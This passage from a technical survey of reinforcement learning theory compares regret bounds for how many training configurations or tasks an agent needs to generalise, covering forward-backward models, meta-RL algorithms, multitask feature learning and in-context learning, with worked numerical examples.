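average regret ≤ 3R / (1 − γ) × (ε_N + Δ_est)

Regret is measured against the instance-optimal policy and averaged over the states and actions of the test configuration. The factor R/(1 − γ) is the largest possible return. The other two terms are the approximation error ε_N and the estimation error Δ_est.

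The approximation error is the error that remains even with unlimited data, because F and B have a limited size:

ε_N = min over F and B of [ max over training configurations i of ‖M_i − F·B‖ ]

M_i is the successor measure of the optimal policy in configuration i, and ‖M_i − F·B‖ is its distance from the networks' approximation. Each choice of F and B has a largest distance across the training configurations, and ε_N is the smallest value of that largest distance over all possible choices.

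The estimation error, Δ_est, is the additional error from learning F and B from a finite dataset. If rewards lie between 0 and R, regret cannot exceed R/(1 − γ), so the bound is uninformative unless ε_N and Δ_est sum to less than a third.

Adding a configuration cannot reduce ε_N. Any F and B that fit 26 configurations to within some distance also fit the first 25 to within that distance, so the smallest achievable worst-case distance for 26 is at least as large as for 25. More configurations can therefore improve the bound only by reducing Δ_est.

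Bobrin and colleagues accept this point. They note that the growth of ε_N affects only the approximation term, that more configurations may also bring more data and so reduce the estimation error, and that "the net effect on regret is empirical". An earlier version of the paper, whose bound had no estimation term, concluded that worst-case regret increases with the number of training configurations. In the sweep, however, average scores improved.

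### Why the bound does not predict the plateau

With that caveat, the bound is compatible with a curve of any shape. It could fall if Δ_est shrinks faster than ε_N grows, or rise if the reverse is true, and the paper does not measure either term. For a fall to end at about 25 configurations, Δ_est would have to stop shrinking there, and nothing in the theorem explains why it would.

In PointMass, even the fall is hard to explain with the bound. The total amount of data is fixed, so as N grows, each successor measure has to be estimated from fewer transitions, and Δ_est has no obvious reason to shrink. Yet the test score rose steeply. The improvement must come from something the bound leaves out, most likely better transfer from training layouts to new ones.

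The proof in the earlier version does not deal with transfer. It bounds the regret in each training configuration by the error of F and B in that same configuration. The theorem is stated for unseen configurations, and the coverage assumption links the two by requiring that every state-action pair in the test also occurs in the training data. Coverage here refers to states and actions, not to configurations as it has so far.

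In Four-Rooms, the state is just a pair of coordinates. Once every square has been open in at least one training layout, and the recordings include every move from it, any new layout meets the assumption. So the training data can satisfy the assumption without containing any layout similar to the test layout. The assumption also does not require the encoder to produce a useful h for the new layout.

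Low training error does not guarantee low regret in a new layout, even one with the same squares and moves. An agent that receives only an index number for each layout could learn a good policy for every training layout. But a new index number carries no information about where the walls are, so the agent would have no basis for choosing a route.

To explain the plateau, a bound would need a term for the error of F and B on the h of an unseen configuration. That term could fall as N grows, for the same reason that the distance to the nearest training configuration does. Some theorems on the number of sampled tasks contain a term that shrinks with N, but they apply to a different kind of agent.

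### The refinement for clusters

A second theorem concerns Rotation-FB. It groups the training configurations into clusters according to the direction of h, and assumes that the task vectors of different clusters are perpendicular to one another. The approximation error then depends on the largest cluster, with k_max members, and not on N:

ε_N ≤ ε_{k_max}

If 50 layouts fall into ten clusters of five, the networks only have to fit five layouts at a time. New configurations then neither loosen nor tighten the bound on the approximation error, provided they form new clusters or join small ones. If every layout has its own cluster, k_max is 1 for every N and the bound is flat from the first layout. But the measured curve rose steeply between 10 and about 25 layouts.

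The proof also needs conditions that the method does not meet. The proof minimises the error separately for each cluster, which requires F and B to have separate parts for each cluster, but Rotation-FB uses the same B for all layouts. In Four-Rooms, the vectors also have only 100 entries, so at most 100 can be perpendicular to one another.

The task vectors are not tightly clustered either. The researchers set κ to 50 in Four-Rooms, and by the standard formula a typical vector in 100 dimensions is then about 65° from the centre of its cluster. Cones around two perpendicular directions overlap once they extend more than 45°, so the theorem's clean partition is at best an approximation. Samples from different clusters will still usually be close to perpendicular, because random vectors in 100 dimensions almost always are.

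Complete separation might not be desirable. In AntWind, the encoder places neighbouring winds close together on a circle, so their directions are far from perpendicular. This probably helps the agent in an unseen wind, because it can draw on what it learned in similar ones. Giving each wind its own perpendicular direction would remove interference between winds, but the agent would then have no similar winds to draw on when it met a new one.

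### Tests by other researchers

The closest independent test uses only two training configurations. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2025), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, trained FB models on simulated robots with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times their usual values, then tested them at the usual values (interpolation) and at double (extrapolation). Their version, FB-M, has a recurrent memory of the last 32 steps, so it can infer the dynamics while acting, without a separate recording.

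*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, in this test, plain FB without memory matched an oracle trained with full information in two of three environments when interpolating, but fell short in all three when extrapolating. FB-M, the version with memory, matched or beat every other method in all settings. Giving the network the four most recent observations and actions as extra inputs, without a recurrent memory, lowered scores below those of plain FB in five of six cases.

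Two configurations were therefore nearly enough for plain FB in this family of robots, but in the mazes it stayed near random play however many layouts it trained on. The robots' configurations probably overlap in Benad and colleagues' sense, while two maze layouts with different doors may need different routes. So 25 configurations is a poor guide for families whose configurations overlap.

Later FB models for humanoid robots also give the policy information about its surroundings. *BFM-Zero* uses randomised physics and the robot's recent history in training, and runs on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. In *P-BFM* (2026), the policy perceives the terrain directly, and the task vector specifies only what the robot should do.

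Nobody seems to have repeated the sweep with more layouts or with smaller steps around the bend. According to Bobrin and colleagues, training the encoder and the FB model takes about an hour on a single graphics card, so eight values of N from 10 to 1,000, with five training runs each, would take about 40 hours. Running the sweep twice, once with the total data fixed and once with the data per layout fixed, would double the training time, not counting the time to record the extra data. It would show how much the plateau depends on which of the two is held fixed.

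## How many sampled tasks guarantee good average performance

The regret bound of Bobrin and colleagues has no term for transfer from the training configurations to a new one. Other theorems have such a term because they assume that the N training configurations, which this literature calls tasks, and the test configuration are drawn independently from one distribution. These theorems give a value of N at which the trained policy's average return is, with high probability, within a chosen tolerance ε of a benchmark. The required N depends heavily on the benchmark, and for the instance-optimal one no N is large enough in general.

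### Why no number of tasks guarantees the instance-optimal return

Ye and colleagues prove this with a problem that lasts a single step. It has M configurations and M actions, and action i earns a reward of 1 in configuration i and nothing in the others. One can picture M closed boxes, of which the agent may open one, with the configuration determining which box holds the prize. If the prize is in box i with probability p_i and the agent opens box i with probability q_i, then

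average return = sum over i of p_i × q_i ≤ largest p_i

With ten equally likely boxes, the agent wins 0.1 on average and the instance-optimal policy always wins 1, so the regret is 0.9. With M boxes it is 1 − 1/M. Training on a million configurations lets the agent estimate the ten probabilities almost exactly, but its regret is still 0.9. Memory would not help, because the episode ends before the agent has anything to remember.

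The same agent has no regret against the average-optimal benchmark, since no single policy can win more than 0.1. Ye and colleagues therefore use that benchmark for agents that cannot learn during the test, and separately analyse agents that can keep learning. They also conclude that training in an environment close to the target is better than training on a diverse set if a large loss in one particular configuration would be unacceptable.

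### Finding the average-optimal policy

Their algorithm, OMERM (optimistic model-based empirical risk minimisation), looks for the policy with the best average return over the N sampled configurations. It assumes finite lists of states and actions and a total reward of at most 1 per episode. Each round has four steps:

1. In every training configuration, estimate the dynamics and rewards from the results of each action so far.
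2. Add a bonus to the estimated reward of each action, with larger bonuses for actions that have had fewer trials, and use these figures to calculate the return of a policy in each configuration.
3. Choose the policy with the highest calculated return, averaged over the N configurations.
4. Run this policy for one episode in every configuration and add the results to the data.

After the last round, the algorithm outputs one of the chosen policies at random. With high probability, the bonuses make the calculated returns at least as high as the true ones. A policy with a high calculated return is therefore either good or uses actions with few trials, in which case running it supplies the missing data. The guarantee holds with probability 2/3. Repeating the whole procedure and keeping the best result raises this to any desired level.

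The required number of configurations comes from a separate argument. For one fixed policy, the returns in N random configurations are N independent numbers between 0 and 1, and their average approaches the true average at a rate of 1/√N. But the algorithm chooses among many policies, and a bad one could look good on the training set by luck. To rule this out, the estimates for all candidate policies must be accurate at once. For m policies, all the errors are, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

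√(2 log(2m/δ) / N)

By this formula, estimating the average returns of 1,000 policies to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 2,100 configurations. For a million policies it takes about 3,500. The increase is small because the number of policies appears only inside the logarithm.

Policies that choose actions at random are infinite in number, so the proof replaces them with a finite set that comes close to all of them. For an episode of H steps, the action probabilities of every policy must be within ε/(12H) of those of some member of the set. The covering number is the size of the smallest such set, and the theorem gives

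N = constant × log(covering number) / ε²

Halving the tolerance takes four times as many configurations, as in supervised learning. If the policy can take any action in any state, the logarithm of the covering number is roughly the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps per episode. The Four-Rooms maze has at most 81 open squares, four moves and 100 steps per episode, so the product is at most 32,400. Guaranteeing a tolerance of 0.1 then takes about 3.2 million layouts, and the constant in the proof multiplies this by about 70. For a neural network policy that satisfies some smoothness conditions, the logarithm is roughly the number of weights, so a network with a million weights would need about 100 million configurations at the same tolerance, before constants.

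The theorem counts experience within each configuration separately from the number of configurations. OMERM needs on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes in each configuration, where S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. In this maze, that comes to 26 billion episodes per layout. More training on the sampled layouts does not reduce the N in the theorem.

The guarantee also covers only policies that choose actions based on the current state and the step number. In the example of the motor that may be wired backwards, the best such policy fails half the time. OMERM would find a policy nearly as good as that one, but no better.

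### Policies that use their history

The Bayes-optimal benchmark is more demanding because its policy can use everything it has observed. *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman, 2021) analyses how far a policy trained on N configurations falls short of this benchmark over T steps, which can span several episodes. The analysis assumes unlimited practice in the training configurations, so only N is limited.

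Counting policies works badly here because a policy now has to specify an action for every possible history. With ten states, two actions and two possible rewards, each step has 40 possible outcomes, so there are about 160 billion histories of seven steps. The logarithm of the number of policies grows in proportion to the number of histories, so the N required by the counting argument grows 40-fold with every additional step.

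Some exponential growth is unavoidable, as Tamar and colleagues show with a family of 2^T configurations, each with its own binary code of T digits. For T steps the agent's actions have no effect, and it watches the digits appear one by one, each with a small chance of error. It then presses one of two buttons, and an arbitrary rule determines which is correct for each code.

A training set of 2^T random draws will miss about 37% of the codes. The agent can read a missing code almost perfectly but has no information about which button goes with it. If a coin toss decided each code's button, the agent will press the wrong one for a missing code half of the time, which makes the regret about 18% of the reward. This is the outcome after 1,024 draws with ten digits and after a million with twenty. Tamar and colleagues state the result for the policy that does best on the training set, but with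 a coin-toss rule no training method could do better, because the codes in the training set contain no information about the others.

Most real problems have more structure than this, and regularisation can then help. Tamar and colleagues add a penalty at each step that is largest when the policy commits to one action and smallest when it spreads its probability evenly. With this penalty, removing one configuration from the training set changes the trained policy's return by at most a constant divided by λN, where λ is the weight of the penalty. A policy that depends so little on any single configuration cannot rely on memorised solutions. Leaving out smaller terms, its regret satisfies

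regret ≤ 2λT + constant × D² / (λ√N)

The first term accounts for the harm from discouraging decisive behaviour, and the second for the risk of overfitting. Making λ proportional to N^(−1/4) balances the two, and the regret bound then scales as D × N^(−1/4).

D measures how much more likely a history can be in one configuration than in another. If the probability of a single step differs by a factor of at most q, D can be as large as q^T. In the earlier hidden-wind example, a drift to the right has probability 0.9 under one wind and 0.1 under the other, so q is 9. After ten steps, q^T is about 3.5 billion, and N would have to exceed 10^38 for the factor N^(−1/4) to offset it. If a step is possible in one maze and blocked in another, q is infinite, but adding a little noise to every transition makes it finite.

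For a finite list of configurations, the regret bound no longer depends on q^T and falls as N^(−1/3), but the probability of the rarest configuration appears in its denominator. In the example with binary codes this probability is 1/2^T, so the bound still grows exponentially with T.

### Estimating the distribution first

An example from Tamar and colleagues shows why such a restriction is necessary. An agent plays two slot machines, each of which pays a fixed amount between 0 and 1 that varies from session to session. A good policy tries both and stays with the better one. Another policy does the same if the payouts exactly match those of a training session, and otherwise stays with the worse machine. Both policies have the same training score however many sessions the training set contains, but the second chooses the wrong machine in every session with new payouts.

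Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, address this problem by changing what the agent trains on. They describe each configuration by d numbers, such as the wind angle, and use kernel density estimation to estimate how common each combination is, placing a bell curve of width h on each of the N samples and averaging the curves. The agent then trains on draws from this smoothed distribution. The second slot-machine policy would do badly there, because the payouts in almost every draw would differ slightly from those in the original sample.

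The regret depends directly on the quality of the estimate:

regret ≤ 2 × R_max × T × ‖f − f̂‖

Here f is the true distribution, f̂ is the estimate, ‖f − f̂‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between f and f̂, and R_max is the largest possible reward per step. Since no policy can earn more than R_max × T, an error in the distribution changes a policy's average return by at most R_max × T × ‖f − f̂‖. The bound has a factor of 2 because the error can make the trained policy look better than it is and the Bayes-optimal policy look worse.

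A wide bell curve blurs the distribution, while a narrow one leaves the estimate sensitive to the particular sample. With the best width, the result is

regret ≤ constant × T × (log N / N)^(α / (2α + d))

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how smooth the true distribution of configurations is. With α = 1, the probability density changes at most in proportion to the distance between configurations. The condition concerns only how common configurations are, so it can hold even when similar configurations have different dynamics, for example when closing a door slightly further blocks the best route.

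With α = 1, halving the bound takes 2^(d+2) times as many configurations. The bell curves must be half as wide, which divides the space into 2^d times as many regions. Each region also needs four times as many samples, because the error in estimating a frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The next table compares this with the other results, ignoring logarithms.

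| Result | Benchmark | Bound falls as | Increase in N to halve it | Increase in N to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Average-optimal | N^(−1/2) | 4 times | 100 times |
| Tamar and colleagues, regularised policy | Bayes-optimal | N^(−1/4) | 16 times | 10,000 times |
| Rimon and colleagues, d = 1 | Bayes-optimal | N^(−1/3) | 8 times | 1,000 times |
| Rimon and colleagues, d = 2 | Bayes-optimal | N^(−1/4) | 16 times | 10,000 times |
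| Rimon and colleagues, d = 6 | Bayes-optimal | N^(−1/8) | 256 times | 100 million times |

When two factors vary, density estimation and regularisation give the same rate. The bound for density estimation grows linearly with T, while the bound for regularised policies can grow as q^T. Regularisation has the better guarantee if episodes are short, many factors vary and the configurations produce similar histories.

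The value of d depends on the description. Describing a maze with 81 squares, four moves and two reward values by the probability of every transition and reward takes almost 27,000 numbers, which makes the bound useless. Often, however, the configurations vary in only a few directions within this large space. Rimon and colleagues (2022) therefore also analyse a version that finds those directions with principal component analysis, a standard linear method, and estimates the distribution only along them. The exponent then depends on the smaller dimension, but the bound gains a term for variation in the remaining directions, and part of that term does not shrink as N grows. Unlike the basic version, this analysis requires similar configurations to have similar dynamics.

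### Forty goals on a half-circle

In another experiment from the same paper, an agent on a plane has to find a goal hidden on a half-circle. The Bayes-optimal agent follows the arc until it finds the goal, then heads straight for it in later episodes. The researchers trained the belief-based method VariBAD on fixed sets of 10, 20, 30 or 40 goals and tested it on 50 others, with 15 runs per setting.

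They compared VariBAD with VariBAD Dream, a version that also trains on generated tasks. By the end of an episode, VariBAD's encoder has compressed what it observed about the task into a few numbers. VariBAD Dream applies kernel density estimation to these numbers, draws new ones, and uses VariBAD's decoder network to simulate the corresponding rewards and movements.

With 10 training goals, VariBAD failed on new goals both with and without generated tasks. With 20 and 30, the generated tasks brought a modest improvement. With 40, plain VariBAD was already close to optimal, so generated tasks could add little. Generating tasks by averaging the numbers for existing ones worked less well. One possible reason is that the average of two points on an arc lies inside the half-circle, where there are no goals.

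The goal's position on the arc is a single number, so d is 1. Increasing N from 10 to 40 then lowers the bound by only 37%, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the agent in the experiment went from failure to near-optimal performance over the same range.

A rough coverage calculation comes closer to the observed threshold. *MAMBA*, a later paper by Rimon, Jurgenson and colleagues (2024), describes a common version of the task in which the half-circle has a radius of 1 and the agent earns rewards within 0.2 of the goal. Each training goal then covers a stretch of about 0.4 on an arc of length π. Ignoring the ends of the arc, N training goals leave a share of (1 − 0.4/π)^N uncovered, which is 26% for 10 goals, 7% for 20, 2% for 30 and 0.4% for 40.

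### Tasks that split into parts

*MAMBA* extends the density-estimation bound to tasks with several independent parts. An example is a row of six rooms, each with a hidden goal, where the agent has to find the goals in order. If the position of each goal is treated as one number, d = 6, so halving the bound takes 256 times as many configurations.

If one instead estimates the distribution for each room separately, the exponent depends only on the most complicated room, and halving the bound takes 8 times as many sampled tasks. Twenty sampled tasks contain twenty goal positions for each room, and combining these freely across six rooms gives 20^6, or 64 million, different tasks. The bound still grows in proportion to the number of rooms, because more rooms make episodes longer.

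This requires the parts to be independent. If the goal in the first room indicated where to look in the fifth, freely recombining the rooms would break that connection. The theorem also assumes that the agent moves from one part to the next at fixed times, whereas in the rooms it moves on when it finds a goal, so the match is only approximate.

The paper's experiments test a related idea, that an agent does better in such tasks if it concentrates on the current part. VariBAD trains its encoder to predict the whole episode, while MAMBA learns to predict only one step ahead and uses these predictions to train its policy. With three rooms, VariBAD scored 159 and MAMBA 156, but with five rooms VariBAD scored 0.9 and MAMBA 113. VariBAD's score rose only to 15 when it had to predict just the ten transitions around the current step, so most of the difference between the methods must have other causes.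 The experiments vary the number of rooms but not the number of training tasks, so they do not test the rate in the theorem.

### Why the bounds are so much larger than the observed thresholds

The constants alone make the bounds too large to use as estimates. For a single factor that runs from 0 to 1, the constants in the density-estimation bound keep the guaranteed regret above the largest possible regret until N exceeds four million, whereas 40 goals were enough on the half-circle.

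Part of the excess comes from assuming that the agent loses its whole return whenever the estimated distribution is wrong. Suppose the estimate makes goals on the left half of the arc 20% too common. The agent would still follow the arc until it found the goal, and would lose at most a little time by starting from the wrong end. It would lose a lot only if the estimate gave some stretch of the arc almost no probability, so that the agent learned to skip it.

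A different weakness of the bound for average-optimal policies is that it must hold for all policies at once, including those that choose an arbitrary action in each square. Training rarely produces such policies, but they still add to the logarithm of the covering number. A policy that reads the walls around it and searches for the exit takes far less information to specify than an arbitrary one.

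The theorems must also hold for the worst problem that meets their assumptions, such as the binary codes with arbitrary answers. In a maze, by contrast, most of what the agent learns from one layout is useful in the next. The RandomMazes agents failed on 32% of new mazes after training on 1,000 and on about 2% after training on 64,000. If the failure rate fell steadily, it halved each time the number of mazes grew about 2.8-fold. This is faster than any rate in the table, even though the mazes varied in far more than one dimension. The comparison is not exact, because the failure rate is measured against solving every maze, and the agents also had limited training steps.

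The theorems assume that training finds the best or nearly the best policy for the sampled tasks, so they do not cover plateaus caused by a small network or stalled training.

The bounds can also be too optimistic, because they assume that test configurations come from the same distribution as training configurations. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies the harder case in which the training and test distributions differ.

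The worst cases also become much less severe if the agent has several attempts. In the binary code example, an agent with k attempts at the same configuration can press either button the first time, see whether it was right, and press the correct one from then on. Tamar and colleagues point out that it then loses at most 1/k of the total reward, regardless of how many codes it trained on.

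## Regret when the agent can keep learning after deployment

An agent that gets several attempts at the same configuration can recover from a wrong first guess, so it can approach the instance-optimal return even where no fixed policy could. Ye and colleagues study an agent that plays K episodes in one unknown test configuration and may change its policy after each. They measure cumulative regret, the total return lost over all K episodes:

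regret over K episodes = sum over k = 1 to K of (V* − V_k)

V* is the return of the instance-optimal policy, and V_k is the expected return of the policy the agent uses in episode k. The researchers average this sum over test configurations.

In the closed-box example, suppose the prize is equally likely to be in any of ten boxes and stays in the same box across episodes. An agent that opens an untried box after each failure fails 4.5 times on average and then wins every time, so its expected regret over 1,000 episodes is 4.5. An agent that cannot learn has an expected regret of 900.

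For larger problems, the standard guarantee without prior training is a regret of order √(S × A × H × K) over K episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. This assumes a total reward of at most 1 per episode. The bound on average loss per episode falls as 1/√K. In the Four-Rooms maze, S × A × H is at most 32,400. No agent can lose more than 1 per episode, so the guarantee is uninformative until K exceeds 32,400. Prior training in similar mazes should spare the agent much of this exploration.

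### Collecting policies and discarding the bad ones

Ye and colleagues propose the policy collection-elimination (PCE) algorithm. In training, it samples N configurations, learns a near-optimal policy for each, and runs every policy in every sampled configuration. A policy covers a configuration if its return there is close to both the best known return for that configuration and the return it earned in the configuration it was trained in. The algorithm then picks a small set of policies that together cover nearly all the samples, and stores each policy with its expected return. If N is too small to estimate the coverage reliably, the algorithm doubles N and repeats the process.

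In the test, the agent starts with the policy that has the highest stored return. Once its average return so far differs from the stored return by too much to be chance, it discards the policy and tries the one with the next highest stored return. If a policy earns its stored return, the agent can keep it, since no remaining policy has a higher one.

Detecting a shortfall of Δ per episode takes about 1/Δ² episodes. A policy that survives n episodes therefore falls short by at most about 1/√n per episode, and costs about √n in total. With C policies on the list, the worst case is an even split of the K episodes, which costs C × √(K/C) = √(C × K). The theorem has the same form:

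regret ≤ constant × [ √(C(D) × K) × log K + C(D) ]

C(D) is the smallest number of configurations whose combined probability exceeds 1 − δ, with δ = 1/√K. The algorithm can ignore the rest because they occur with probability at most 1/√K and cause regret of at most K when they do, so they add at most √K to the average regret.

For K = 10,000, δ is 0.01. If the configurations have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the six most common make up 98.4% of cases and the seven most common 99.2%, so C(D) is 7. If there are 100 equally likely configurations, 99 make up exactly 99%, which is not enough, so C(D) is 100.

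| Distribution | K | C(D) | √(C(D) × K) | Per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 10,000 | 7 | 265 | 0.026 |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 1,000,000 | 10 | 3,162 | 0.003 |
| 100 equally likely | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 100 equally likely | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

These figures leave out constants and the factor log K, which is 9.2 for K = 10,000. Including log K raises 265 to about 2,400, and 1,000 to about 9,200 out of a possible 10,000. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing distributions than for predicting a loss.

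The bound now contains C(D), which measures the variety of configurations, instead of the size of the maze and the length of the episode. C(D) may still overstate the difficulty, because one policy can cover many configurations, so the list of policies can be much shorter than C(D). Ye and colleagues suggest that further assumptions about how the policies are learned might allow a bound that uses the number of policies needed instead of C(D).

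They also prove a matching lower bound. For any method of training and testing, there is a distribution for which the regret is at least of order √(C(D) × K), or K if that is smaller, however many configurations the agent has trained on. In such cases, once the list covers the distribution, training on more configurations cannot reduce the order of the regret.

The theorem requires on the order of C(D) × K training configurations. When K = 10,000, that product is 70,000 for the first distribution and a million for the second. By the coverage formula used earlier for warehouse layouts, 458 random draws from 100 equally likely configurations leave only 1% unseen on average. The theorem requires far more because the algorithm has to estimate its own coverage to within 1% without knowing how many configurations exist.

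### When knowing the distribution stops helping

Ye and colleagues also consider an agent that knows the exact distribution of configurations, which it could not learn from any finite training set. They prove that there are problems in which this knowledge reduces regret by at most a factor of 16 once K is large enough. This holds for every distribution with a continuous, positive density, including one sharply concentrated around a few typical configurations. They conjecture that the true limit is close to 1, meaning almost no benefit.

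The problems are slot machines whose average payouts can take any value between 0 and 1. Telling apart two machines whose payouts differ by Δ takes about log K/Δ² pulls. Each pull of the worse machine adds Δ to the regret, so the total regret is about log K/Δ. As K grows, a growing share of the regret comes from nearly equal machines. Under a smooth distribution, two nearly equal machines are about equally likely to be the better one, so knowing the distribution does not help the agent choose between them.

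When K is small, prior knowledge can help a lot, since an agent without it starts with a random guess. The theorem also depends on payouts varying continuously. If there are only M possible configurations, C(D) never exceeds M, and PCE keeps its advantage over learning from scratch for every K, provided M is much smaller than S × A × H.

### Identifying one configuration among many

An agent can also keep learning through its memory, without changing its weights. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) analyse domain randomisation for such agents in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They treat the simulator as a set of MDPs, one of which matches the real world, and assume that training finds the best history-dependent policy for an MDP drawn at random from the set. They then compare this policy's return over H steps in the real world with that of the instance-optimal policy.

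If the set is finite and any two MDPs differ clearly in at least one state and action, the loss is of order log³ H. If some MDPs are hard to tell apart, or if the set is infinite but satisfies a smoothness condition, the loss is of order √H, ignoring logarithmic factors. In both cases, the loss per step approaches zero as H grows. Ignoring constants, log³ H falls below √H at about 24 million steps, so the logarithmic rate is better only for very long runs.

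The agent needs memory to achieve this result, as did the robot whose motor may be wired backwards. Chen and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other within a bounded average time. Otherwise the loss can grow in proportion to H, which is the worst possible rate. For example, a robot that must choose between two one-way doors before it can find out which leads to the goal cannot use what it learns afterwards.

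Mutti and Tamar (2024), in *Test-Time Regret Minimization in Meta Reinforcement Learning*, start from perfect training, in which the agent knows all M possible configurations exactly but not which one it is in. They measure regret against the instance-optimal policy in the worst configuration instead of on average. They adapt an algorithm from Chen and colleagues that compares two candidates at a time. The agent goes to the state where the candidates' dynamics differ most, tries the relevant action repeatedly, and eliminates the candidate that fits the results less well. When only one candidate is left, it follows that candidate's best policy for the remaining episodes. The resulting bound is

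regret ≤ constant × H × M² × log(M × K) / λ⁴

where λ measures how clearly any two configurations differ in at least one state and action. The two motor wirings have the largest possible λ, which is 2, because a single move distinguishes them. For configurations that differ only slightly in mass, λ is small, and halving it raises the bound 16-fold. The bound includes this cost even when the same policy would work for both masses and the agent has no need to tell them apart.

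Mutti and Tamar prove that regret must grow at least in proportion to M, the number of possible configurations, if the only structure is a clear difference between each pair. Even a perfectly trained agent has more candidates to rule out when M is larger. Further structure can reduce regret. With 100 configurations, the M² term in the bound is 10,000. If the configurations form ten clusters of ten and the agent can identify the cluster first, that term falls to 200. Mutti and Tamar compare clusters to film genres, since a recommendation system can find out which genre a user likes before it looks for particular films. If each test can eliminate half of the remaining candidates, the term falls to about 7.

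### Features that many tasks share

The results so far treat each configuration separately. *Provable General Function Class Representation Learning in Multitask Bandits and MDPs* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) and *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) assume instead that the tasks share structure that the agent can learn once. In every task, the expected return of an action is a weighted sum of the same k features, and only the weights differ between tasks. The agent learns N tasks side by side, playing K episodes in each.

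Both papers prove the same bound on the total regret over all N tasks. Dividing it by N gives the regret per task:

regret per task ≤ constant × H × [ √(K d k) + √(K d G / N) + K I √d ]

G measures the complexity of the features, and for a neural network it is roughly the number of weights. The eluder dimension, d, is roughly how many inputs in a row can have values that the agent cannot predict from the earlier ones. The error, I, measures how far the true returns are from any weighted sum of such features.

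The term with k is the regret from learning the task's own weights, which does not depend on N. The term with G is the regret from learning the features, which the N tasks share, so it falls as 1/√N. An agent that learned every task separately would learn the features N times. The next table uses k = 10 and G = 10,000, and gives regret in units of H√(Kd).

| Tasks (N) | Shared features | Own weights | Sum |
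|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3.2 | 103.2 |
| 10 | 31.6 | 3.2 | 34.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 3.2 | 13.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

This is the clearest formal counterpart of saturation in the regret literature. The first 99 additional tasks reduce regret by 90 units, and the last 9,000 reduce it by about 2. The cost of learning the features equals the cost of learning the individual task at N = G/k, here 1,000 tasks, where G measures the complexity of the features and k is the number of weights per task. Beyond that point, most of the remaining regret comes from learning the individual task. The threshold rises with more complex features and falls with more weights per task.

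The misspecification error I adds √K × I in the same units, whatever the value of N. If I is 0.01, this adds 1 unit after 10,000 episodes per task and 10 units after a million. More tasks cannot remove this error, because the features cannot represent the true returns.

The 2025 paper also proves that the advantage exists for contextual bandits, which are problems with a single step per episode. If N is much larger than k and the best policy is easy enough to confuse with others, learning the tasks independently must incur more total regret than learning them together.

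### What a new task must have in common with the old ones

The bound in the previous section concerns the N training tasks themselves. For an unseen task, Lu and colleagues (2025) keep the learned features fixed and learn only new weights. Their guarantee for this, which they prove for contextual bandits, requires two conditions:

- The new task's weights must be a combination of the training tasks' weights, with coefficients that are not too large.
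- The training data must include enough inputs that determine the values of the inputs in the new task.

With ten features, ten training tasks with linearly independent weight vectors satisfy the first condition for every possible new task, although the coefficients may be large if some of the vectors point in similar directions. Nine tasks always fail the condition for some new tasks, as do 1,000 tasks whose weight vectors all lie in the same nine-dimensional subspace. The number of tasks matters here only because a larger sample is more likely to be diverse.

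The bound for t steps in the new task is

regret ≤ constant × [ t × √(N d (N k + G) / (c K)) + k √t ]

where c, between 0 and 1, measures how well the training data covers the new task. The term with √t is the normal cost of learning k weights. The other term comes from errors in the features and grows in proportion to t, so the agent keeps losing at the same rate until someone improves the features. This term shrinks with more training steps K per task, but it grows with N. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect better transfer from additional tasks once the existing ones satisfy the conditions.

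Lu and colleagues tested transfer with a game in which an agent picks one of several images of handwritten digits, and each digit has a reward that differs between tasks. After training on 5 or 10 tasks, the agent learned three new ones much faster than an agent that started from random features, and 10 tasks worked better than 5. The 5-task agent does not meet the first condition, because a task is a list of ten rewards and a new random list is almost never a combination of five old ones. But five tasks can still be enough to learn to recognise all ten digits, and any new list is then easy to learn. The conditions are therefore sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

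In a 4 × 4 grid maze with varying starting points and lava positions, features from 5 or 10 training tasks helped the agent settle on a good policy in new mazes, but features from a single task did not. Three numbers of training tasks are too few to show when adding more tasks stops helping.

Guo and Moothedath (2026), in *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks that share their dynamics and differ only in rewards. They measure diversity by the smallest nonzero singular value of the matrix of the tasks' reward weights, which is small if the tasks barely differ in some direction. The number of samples their method needs per task grows with the inverse square of this value, so near-duplicate tasks require many more samples. Their agent stops learning after training, so any remaining error in the features causes the same loss in every later episode. With 100 features and an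 error of 0.01 in the shared directions, their bound allows a loss of up to a quarter of the largest possible return.

### Learning from a prompt, and a shifted distribution

A transformer can also learn a new task from a record of its own moves while its weights stay fixed. This is called in-context reinforcement learning. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the model learns to predict the best action in a given state from recorded transitions in a training task. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the trained model behaves like posterior sampling. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the implicit procedure as forming a belief over tasks from the record, drawing one task from that belief, and acting optimally for that task.

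In the earlier example where the wind comes from the left 70% of the time, such an agent would lean left in 70% of first rounds and right in the other 30%. Its first guess would be wrong 42% of the time, against 30% for the Bayes-optimal robot, which always leans left first. Over ten rounds it scores 9.58 on average, against 9.7 for the Bayes-optimal robot.

The belief starts from the training distribution, so a different test distribution can increase regret. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons*, give the bound

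average test regret ≤ B × constant × S × H^(3/2) × √(K × A)

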